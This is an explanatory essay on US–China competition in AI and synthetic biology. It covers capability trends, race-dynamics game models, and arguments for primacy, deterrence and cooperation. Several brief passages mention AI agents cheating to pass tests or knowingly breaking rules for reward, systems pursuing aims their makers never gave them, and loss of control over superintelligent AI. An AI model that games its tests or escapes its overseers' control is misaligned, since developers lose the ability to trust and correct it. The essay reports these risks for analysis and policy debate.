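# US–China rivalry in AI and synthetic biology: uncontrolled risk or joint management

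## The rivalry, the technologies and the range of outcomes

The United States and China compete for the lead in artificial intelligence (AI) and in synthetic biology, the design and building of biological parts, genomes or organisms. The competition is commercial, military and diplomatic. Washington restricts Chinese access to the most advanced computer chips, though it licenses some sales. In autumn 2025 Beijing imposed new export controls on the rare earths that chipmakers need. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, calls the two countries the world's only AI superpowers in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). The size of the gap between them is disputed, but a rule for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) would have little effect if either country stayed outside it.

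AI and synthetic biology can both do harm far from where they are developed or used. Competition between the United States and China may leave that danger without joint controls, or the two governments may come to manage part of it together.

Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental work. Since September 2026, however, the US government has used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) traces this usage to President Trump's dislike of the older term. A US announcement about SI may therefore concern ordinary AI systems.

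### How fast the technologies grow

An exponential technology improves in performance or falls in cost by a roughly constant factor each period. A quantity that doubles every T months multiplies by 2^(12/T) in a year, so modest differences in T soon produce large differences in the total.

The usual measure for AI is the time horizon. METR, a research non-profit, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a human expert. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent works on it, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

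The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, applies the same idea to hacking. Its testers ask models to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the US company Anthropic, this time horizon was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the institute's February 2026 estimate that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute had put the doubling time at eight months. The newer estimate implies nearly sixfold growth in a year, compared with not quite threefold under the older one. The institute derives a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's data on software tasks, whereas METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*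 (2025), found about seven months for the whole period since 2019.

These figures rest on little data for the longest tasks. Only six of the institute's tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the durations of most tasks in the suite are experts' guesses. The institute also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), which lowers scores. Claude Mythos Preview still completed all six long tasks on every attempt, and the suite can hardly measure anything stronger. METR likewise warns that its values above 16 hours are unreliable. The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data posted on the forum LessWrong, changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error in the human times could shift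 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A larger doubt is whether the trend carries over to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks use tidy tasks with a mechanical test of success, and so overstate what agents achieve inside companies. Figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support his view of how much agents can currently do. In October 2026 the company's agents completed on their own an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. But the same figures suggest fast growth. The agents did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, which implies that the horizon at this low success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower progress at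 an 80 per cent success rate, which is more relevant for work that nobody checks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tries to cover less tidy tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

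The best-known trend in biology is the falling cost of reading DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funds from 2001 to 2022, and Front Line Genomics compares these costs with Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years. From 2008 sequencing costs fell much faster than that rule would predict. The fall was uneven. Future Timeline (2026), a popular website, describes a plunge to a few thousand dollars per human genome by 2012, a flatter stretch at $600 to $1,000 from the mid-2010s, and a recent approach to $100 under very high-throughput research conditions. Taken at face value, the last two figures imply that the cost halved every three to four years, slower than Moore's law and far slower than the AI trend, but the earlier figure is a customer's price and the later one is a laboratory's best case. Throughput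 has also grown. According to Synthesis (2025), one current machine can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year, and starting a run takes about an hour of human work.

To make a dangerous organism, a laboratory must write or alter DNA and then get the result to grow, so cheap DNA sequencing is not enough by itself. AI may make the second step easier. When the AI Security Institute published its first report on trends, the UK government said that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do.

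### Why the danger crosses borders

A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can infect people in any country, and an AI agent that attacks computers can reach them wherever they are online. Copying is easy in both fields. An AI model is a file of numbers, and once a developer releases an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public, so that anyone can run or alter it), no government can recall it. A genetic sequence can also be stored as a file, and the organism that a laboratory makes from it may reproduce. Controls on scarce materials, which nuclear policy has relied on heavily, are therefore less effective in these fields.

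Civil and military uses also overlap. Sullivan points out that a fairly straightforward line separates nuclear power from nuclear weapons, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency has long policed it, whereas the same AI model can speed up research and help to kill. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, though its designers had left no deliberate way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human team defended the network, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do to a guarded one. The skill the models showed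 would help defenders find holes in a network and attackers exploit them.

This overlap creates a security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe and prompts it to respond. Suppose that one country trains AI agents to find flaws in the software of its own power grid. The agents would find flaws in a neighbour's grid just as well. The neighbour cannot tell what they are for, so it builds agents of its own, and the first country now faces a new threat even though neither had planned an attack.

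Military planners face a similar problem with speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on its recommendations. He also concedes that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war are still lacking, which suggests that this risk is not yet well understood.

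The dangers themselves have three sources, and the two governments' interests differ from one to the next.

- Accident: harm that nobody intended, such as a leak from a laboratory, an agent that goes beyond its task, or a military system that sets off a clash. Sullivan adds a market crash caused by automated trading and, further off, a powerful AI system that pursues aims its makers never gave it.
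- Misuse by non-state actors: terrorists or criminals who use the technology to cripple infrastructure or make a weapon. The important quantity is uplift, the added ability that a tool gives a person to carry out a harmful task.
- Deliberate use by a state: an attack, or the threat of one, with AI systems or engineered organisms.

Both governments lose from accidents, and both have reason to fear terrorists. Arms control has mostly dealt with deliberate use by states, which sets the two governments against each other. In the first hours of an outbreak or a computer intrusion, the victim may not know whether it faces an accident, a crime or an attack by a state, and it may respond to the wrong one. A government that could quickly and credibly say it had caused an accident would reduce that danger, though a government that had attacked on purpose would have strong reason to say the same.

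### Five rungs of cooperation

Several arrangements lie between uncontrolled risk and joint management, and they can be roughly ranked by how much each state has to give up.

| Rung | What an observer would see if the two states had reached it |
|---|---|
| No coordination | No regular talks on the technology and no office to call; each government learns of the other's accidents from the press or from spies |
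| Channels for warning | Named offices on both sides, a shared idea of what counts as an incident, test messages and, in time, a real warning |
| Narrow safeguards | The same written rule on a particular use in both capitals, followed by changed orders, laws or purchases |
| Verified limits | A limit on something countable, with inspectors, instruments or records through which each side checks the other |
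| A joint institution | A standing body with its own staff and budget, whose decisions bind both states even when they dislike them |

A narrow safeguard is any limited rule or channel that rivals accept while they continue to compete. A hotline fits this definition but has its own rung because it requires a state only to communicate, not to hold back as a rule does. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It matters most where a party might attempt a breakout, which is a secret or sudden advance after agreeing to hold back. The response window is the time the other parties then have to act before the advantage becomes decisive.

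On AI, the two countries have moved beyond the lowest level of cooperation. Their officials met in Geneva in 2024 for a first session on AI risks, which by Sullivan's account produced no significant results. In September 2026 the governments agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warnings of serious AI incidents, and to hold a regular dialogue. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In a November speech, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as something the two sides were creating, which suggests that it was not yet in use. The Azerbaijani news agency Report quoted the speech in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

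The two countries have put one narrow safeguard in writing. In November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping stated jointly that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan recalls that this sentence took more than a year to negotiate. At the institute's 4.7-month doubling time, the length of hacking task that a model can manage would have grown about sixfold in a year. Two years later, according to Bessent's account to the broadcaster CNBC, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The newer understanding is much broader than the nuclear statement but also much weaker, because officers and inspectors have no text to consult.

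The two countries have no verified limit on AI. Sullivan thinks compliance would be harder to check than it was for missiles and warheads, because those have signatures that an outsider can detect and count, while an algorithm has to be examined for everything it might be able to do. A joint institution is even further off. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he told the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful". The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for a global agreement and intends to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

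States need not move through the levels of cooperation in order, and AI and synthetic biology may be at different levels at the same time. A higher level is not always safer, because a hotline that officials answer may prevent more harm than an institution that neither country obeys.

### Four views

Pessimists expect rivalry to leave the risks unchecked, because neither country will slow down while it believes the other is pressing ahead. Others think safety could come from one country gaining a decisive advantage (a technological lead large enough to let it impose its will on the rest), or from each country using threats to deter the other from seeking one. Some, including Sullivan, think competitors can agree on narrow safeguards and keep competing. Still others think only a binding stewardship arrangement will be enough, meaning a standing agreement by which states jointly limit, inspect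 or govern a dangerous technology.

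## The view that rivalry will leave the risks unchecked

Washington and Beijing may cut corners on safety even if both want safe technology and each knows that the other does too, because caution takes time and a rival can use that time to pull ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect a race to superintelligence to leave less time for learning how to control such systems, and to draw money away from that work. It would also encourage secrecy, which makes public debate about the danger harder.

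People who see the danger clearly can still join the race. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, warned in 2017 that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that by 2025 Amodei had become a staunch proponent of winning it. Someone who thinks the race has already begun can come to support winning it without caring any less about safety, because they would prefer that the winner be careful.

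### When caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and only its level of safety then matters. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

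A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, sets how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. When μ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that a team gains little by reducing its safety slightly.

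Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would also cause a disaster slightly more often in the races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). Teams therefore choose less safety when there are more of them or when they hate losing to each other, and more safety when skill counts for more.

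The model has similar formulas for when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. A few values show how the probability of disaster changes.

| Teams, enmity and weight of skill | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
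| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Halving enmity lowers the danger in every column, and adding teams raises it here. The direction of these changes matters more than the exact percentages, which are not forecasts because nobody has measured μ or e for a real race.

The effect of knowing rivals' capabilities is less intuitive. If every team can see how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. It gains nothing by doing so if the leader sets its safety at Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose full safety when its lead is large, but almost none when a rival is close behind. When teams know only their own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. If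 skill also counts heavily, adding teams can reduce the danger, an exception to the rule about numbers, because a larger field is more likely to include a strong team that wins carefully.

### Luck, secrecy and mistaken rivals

In that model the best score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a contest between two states over a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system or a new biological weapon. The paper calls a race decisive when a small lead in performance makes victory very likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because when luck matters more, a state gains little by giving up safety and both states stay careful.

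The effect of openness also depends on luck, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut their safety drastically. The second effect is stronger in a highly decisive race, which makes open knowledge of capabilities more dangerous than secrecy. In a less decisive race, openness is safer. For the United States and China, published test results could therefore ease the competition or intensify it, depending on how close the two countries turn out to be and how much they think a small lead is worth.

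Beliefs about decisiveness changed during the development of the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell what extra effort would gain, and American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing important results. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and it greatly increased spending. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations had shown only that this was improbable, but the government later went ahead with the first test. Fear of a German bomb drove much of the haste. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

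The missile race of the 1950s started from a similar mistake. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 Washington learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and his co-authors chose such cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it, but they do suggest that a country can race hard against a rival that is barely competing. Decisiveness is hard to measure, and the paper infers it from how fast and how certain officials expected progress to be. By that standard the regular growth of AI time horizons is bad news, because a predictable trend makes the return on extra effort look more certain.

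Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either state can cause a disaster, not just the winner. Both states then choose less safety, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the protection. This version fits biology better than the original one, because a laboratory can cause a disaster without its country winning a race. The deadly anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, for example, came from a Soviet weapons laboratory.

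### Two countries, two games

A simple example with two countries shows why leaders who want safety might still race, and when they might stop. Suppose that winning is worth 100 and losing 20, and that a disaster leaves both countries with nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, which averages 60 without a disaster. If both are cautious, the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, so each can expect 0.95 × 60 = 57. If only one races, it is certain to win unless there is a disaster. The expected results of racing therefore depend on how likely it is to cause one.

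| What the countries do | Disaster risk 20% if one races, 30% if both do | Disaster risk 50% if one races, 60% if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 57 each | 57 each |
| One races alone | 80 for the racer, 16 for the other | 50 for the racer, 10 for the other |
| Both race | 42 each | 24 each |

With the lower risks, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Against a cautious rival it gets 80 instead of 57, and against a racing rival it gets 42 instead of 16. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 42 although both would get 57 if they were cautious. Promises to be cautious do not help, because each country would gain by breaking its own promise even if it fully believed the other's.

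With the higher risks, a country that trusts its rival to be cautious gets 57 by doing the same and only 50 by racing, so mutual caution is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race gets 24 by racing and only 10 by holding back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. The game becomes a trust dilemma when racing alone yields less than mutual caution. If p is the lone racer's risk of disaster, this happens when 100 × (1 − p) falls below 57, or when p exceeds 43 per cent.

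We can also calculate how much trust the countries need. Let q be the probability that the rival is cautious. With the higher risks, caution is worth 57q + 10(1 − q) and racing 50q + 24(1 − q), so caution is the better choice only if q is above two thirds. Each side needs less confidence in the other as the race becomes more dangerous. If the risks rose to 70 per cent for a lone racer and 80 per cent for two, q would need to be above only about 18 per cent.

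Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' own premise, since a country would race only if it expected a decisive military advantage. But an AI that could overpower any army could also overpower the country that built it, if that country lost control. An advantage that large would probably require a very rapid jump in capabilities, which would leave little time to develop controls. A rival that saw the jump coming might attack the data centres first. Even if the country kept control of the system, a few of its people would have more power than its courts and legislature could check. In terms of the example, the risk of racing rises with the size of the prize, which moves the countries from the left column of the table to the right.

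That is a good reason to doubt that racing is inevitable, but the paper claims more than it can support. Katzke and Futerman write that a "non-negligible" probability of these harms is enough for both countries to prefer not to build superintelligence, and that neither would then build it if it believed the other would not. A 20 per cent chance of disaster is far from negligible, yet in the left column each country still races against a rival it knows to be cautious. For their conclusion to hold, each country must prefer mutual caution to winning alone, as well as to mutual racing.

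It is also not enough for only one government to see the danger. If one believes the risks are the lower ones and the other believes they are the higher ones, the optimist races whatever its rival does. The pessimist knows this and races too, since 24 is better than 10. Rendall and colleagues describe the same problem as a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious party decides for everyone.

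The 43 per cent threshold depends heavily on how much the countries think they have to lose. If a government counts disaster as a loss of 100 instead of as zero, the threshold falls to 24 per cent, and at a loss of 300 it falls to 14.5 per cent. Enmity matters as much. If the loser could expect 80 instead of 20, because the winner shared the gains or posed no threat, mutual caution would become stable at 14.5 per cent. If losing were worth nothing, the threshold would rise to 52.5 per cent. A government that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction will accept almost any gamble that improves its odds of winning, which is why Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

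A more elaborate model gives similar results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) fixes the risk of disaster from racing at 15 per cent, a figure derived from surveys of AI researchers, and varies how bad a disaster would be. Suppose two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. In the model, a mutual pause is then stable once each country thinks that losing control would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. A country would pause while its rival raced only if it put that ratio at about 8.9 or higher. Between those values, each country would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same. If one country has a clear lead, it may pause while the other keeps racing, because the laggard can hope to catch up only if the leader is cautious.

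In other models, too, the type of game depends on the circumstances. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, concludes that adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Emanuel Prodan, a US Air Force officer, writes in *The Code War* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that either country would make itself vulnerable by pausing, and also that the two countries must cooperate. These claims can both be true in a trust dilemma.

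### Whether safety really slows a developer down

The first two models assume that safety costs speed. Rendall and colleagues state this as fact but cite only an unpublished 2022 paper in support. The assumption is partly wrong, because some safety work improves the product. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. The method was meant to make AI systems do what people want, and it is also much of the reason customers find chatbots useful. Work to stop AI agents from cheating is a current example. Systems in training often find unintended ways to earn their reward, and some knowingly break rules to get it. A coding agent that cheats to pass its tests raises concerns about control and is also less useful to customers, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it.

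Other precautions do not benefit the customer. Months of testing before a release delay revenue, and a filter that stops a model from helping to make a pathogen may also block honest biologists. A laboratory that spends money on preventing leaks mostly protects people who are not its customers. Competition is likely to preserve the safety that users notice and weaken protection against rare disasters. The race models apply to protection against rare disasters, and better-behaved products are weak evidence that this protection is adequate.

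### China as an argument against rules

Rivalry can also weaken safety through politics, if opponents of regulation persuade a government that rules would help the other country, as they have tried to do. The Trump administration's 2025 AI action plan is titled *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues cite the administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to victory. They also quote the slogan Trump used when playing down calls for a slowdown, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", from a New York Times report of September 2026. In October 2025 thousands of signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be built safely. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies,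 and hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to the $53 billion that the Chinese company Alibaba was putting into its AI plans.

It is harder to show that such appeals changed the outcome. Two of Pethokoukis's three complaints would stand even if China had no AI industry. Rendall and colleagues also recall that in early 2025 the government dismissed most of its AI specialists, including some who worked on safety, but it did so as part of a general purge of recent hires. The same administration has loosened controls on chip exports and let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that was mainly afraid of losing to China would be very unlikely to help it catch up. This administration dislikes regulation anyway, so China may be a convenient reason to avoid it rather than the decisive one.

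The years before that also count against a simple link between rivalry and unchecked risk. The rivalry was already bitter when Washington imposed its first sweeping chip controls on China in October 2022, yet Roussel and colleagues list several safety measures that followed. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, and in November 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England on the dangers of frontier AI. Britain and the United States founded institutes to test models. Rivalry gave opponents of regulation a ready argument, but it did not stop a government that wanted rules from making them.

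Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that the US effort to hold China back has directly blocked progress on an international safety framework, because no guardrails can work worldwide without Chinese companies and officials. In his account, the harm comes more from excluding China than from haste. Triolo is a long-standing critic of the export controls. He wrote before the two governments agreed to a regular AI dialogue in September 2026, so the block was not as complete as he feared.

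### The race at home

Critics of the pessimists' story reply that American AI companies mostly race against each other. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, notes that the "they" in "if we don't build it, then they will" especially means China, but could also mean DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training the largest models and warned of laboratories cutting corners to release products sooner. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not obviously behave as if it were racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people linked to the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is in such a race, and they trace much of the lobbying to the technology industry. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called in August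 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Most of this evidence is about who tells the story, and little of it shows whom executives fear when they set a release date. Some companies have also paused work on their own in 2026, which a model of pure racing would not predict. But if the critics are right, a deal with Beijing would reduce the risk less than its supporters hope. In the simplest case of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity and μ both at 1, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − 1/n. Four American teams and one Chinese team would face a risk of 80 per cent. Removing the Chinese team would lower it only to 75 per cent, while merging the four American teams instead would lower it to 50 per cent.

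A race among American companies is also easier to stop than one with China. Washington can regulate them without Beijing's consent, and a rule that delays each company by a month for testing would not change which one is ahead. The usual objection is that China would gain a month. The idea of a race with China can therefore do harm even if that race exists mainly in American speeches, because it gives companies a reason to resist the only authority that could slow them all down together. Rendall and colleagues fear that the speeches will also persuade China to start racing in earnest.

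## The view that safety comes from one country's lead or from mutual threats

Some strategists accept that the United States and China will go on distrusting each other, and look for ways to stay safe that don't depend on trust. Supporters of American primacy want the United States to stay far enough ahead that it can be careful without being overtaken, or can set the terms of a deal. Supporters of deterrence expect both countries to hold back because each could sabotage the other's attempt to win outright.

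### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for primacy in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his prediction that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would be at stake. He also thought a comfortable lead would leave room to slow down and make the technology safe. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a coalition of democracies take the lead by building AI quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support.

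Bessent, the Treasury secretary, now talks in similar terms. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said in September 2026 (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). He has also said "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). Yet he said in Beijing in May that Washington could have useful discussions with China "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). By November he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models, though he warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

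Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on President Biden's National Security Council, makes a more detailed case for bargaining from strength in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. He puts the US lead at six months to a year and thinks the two countries will eventually need an agreement. But China still believes it can overtake the United States, and McGuire knows of no case in which a trailing state accepted limits on a strategically critical technology before concluding that it had lost the race. He therefore thinks Washington must first convince Beijing that it cannot catch up.

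The case for primacy rests on four claims:

1. AI can give one country a decisive advantage.
2. The rival would misuse that advantage.
3. The United States can hold its lead.
4. A lead buys time for safety.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote the fullest reply. They criticize racing, which they define as acting mainly to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at all mental work. Part of their criticism would not apply to a country that built up a lead and then used it to proceed more cautiously.

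### Whether a lead would be decisive

If the length of tasks that both countries' AI agents can manage doubled every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated for hacking, a six-month lead would let the leader's agents manage tasks about 2.4 times as long as the follower's. That would matter in a conflict, but it would not obviously let one nuclear power dictate to another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that a decisive advantage would require a lead of many AI generations. Military strength also depends on how many drones and other weapons a country can build, and better software does not immediately produce more factories. The Cipher Brief opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that AI has no single threshold beyond which one country gains a decisive advantage. To dominate a nuclear power completely, a country would also have to defeat that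 power's nuclear forces, for example by finding its submarines and mobile launchers or shooting down its missiles.

A lead could grow much faster if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into one year. A country that started doing this six months before its rival would gain about five years of progress at today's pace before the rival began.

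The same arithmetic weakens the claim that a lead gives a country more time for safety. The leader would have six months to test and control systems that would otherwise have arrived over five years, and a six-month pause would use up the whole lead. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a country running this process at full speed would probably lose control of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country has a decisive advantage only while it still controls its AI. A lead is therefore most likely to be decisive when AI advances this fast, which is also when it does least for safety.

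### Who would misuse the advantage

In FedScoop's *The next 24 months in AI could shape the next 100 years* (2025), the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, predicts that Beijing would use superintelligence to flood the world with propaganda, export its surveillance methods and outmanoeuvre American companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum largely agree about the danger, and hold that a rival with that much power would be a grave threat even if it never tried to spread its political system. But they argue that the risk would remain even if the right country won, because a small group in any country could gain control of the winning system and misuse it.

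People in Beijing can make the same argument about the United States. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan that called AI a new focus of international competition, tied it to national security and set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In May 2018 Xi Jinping told an assembly of scientists that China could not ask for, buy or beg for core technologies, and that it could secure its economy and defence only by controlling them itself. On this view, falling behind is already a security threat, because a country that depends on a rival's chips can be cut off whenever the rival chooses. US chip controls are a later example.

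Victor Gao, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," according to NDTV Profit, which cited the South China Morning Post. He accused Washington of pursuing "AI for evil" and said that China's control of rare earths would stop it. Gao does not speak for the government, but his reasoning closely matches Bessent's. Each man thinks that the other country's dominance would be intolerable and that his own country should therefore press ahead.

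Self-reliance and primacy are still different aims. China can be self-reliant without being first, so long as nobody can dominate it or cut it off. Rough parity would satisfy that aim, but a decisive American lead would defeat it. Washington may find it hard to tell the two aims apart. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race to China date from the 2017 plan.

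This is a serious problem for McGuire's strategy, because signs that China is falling behind could lead Beijing to spend more instead of settling. His best example of a losing side that settled is the Soviet Union, which in 1987 agreed to scrap 1,846 missiles in return for 846 American ones. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded that his country could not afford the arms race. That was some four decades into the Cold War, and McGuire's strategy provides little protection while Washington waits for Beijing to reach a similar conclusion.

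### Whether the United States could hold a lead and use it

A country that has fallen behind in AI can catch up by copying published methods, training its models on the answers of a rival's model (distillation), or stealing a model outright. In September 2026, US security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, The Straits Times reported. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which a developer at the top level can withstand the most determined attacks by a well-resourced state. They write that AI companies generally reach level two or three.

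Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that American companies could keep their models from a superpower. They write that at least a tenth of the researchers at most of those companies are Chinese nationals, and that expelling them would drive away talent the American lead depends on. That lead may already be smaller than McGuire thinks, since the article in The Cipher Brief puts it at two to three months.

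Even a secure lead over China would give limited protection against terrorists if Chinese companies publish their models. In July 2026 Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3 within two weeks of releasing it. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model. If Chinese developers are six months behind and keep publishing, anyone can download a model with a dangerous capability about six months after an American company first reaches that capability.

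The idea that a leader can afford caution has better support in theory. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, a competitor that is far ahead can choose more safety. A picture that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith helps explain why. A developer is safe while the most capable system it has built stays below the most capable system it could handle safely. Tests can show that it is about to exceed that limit, but this helps only if the developer can stop, and a developer with a lead loses less by stopping.

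Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so a pause would delay their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have with each generation of systems. Much of the protection also depends on nontechnical measures such as laws and treaties, and governments don't pass or negotiate these twice as fast when AI improves twice as fast.

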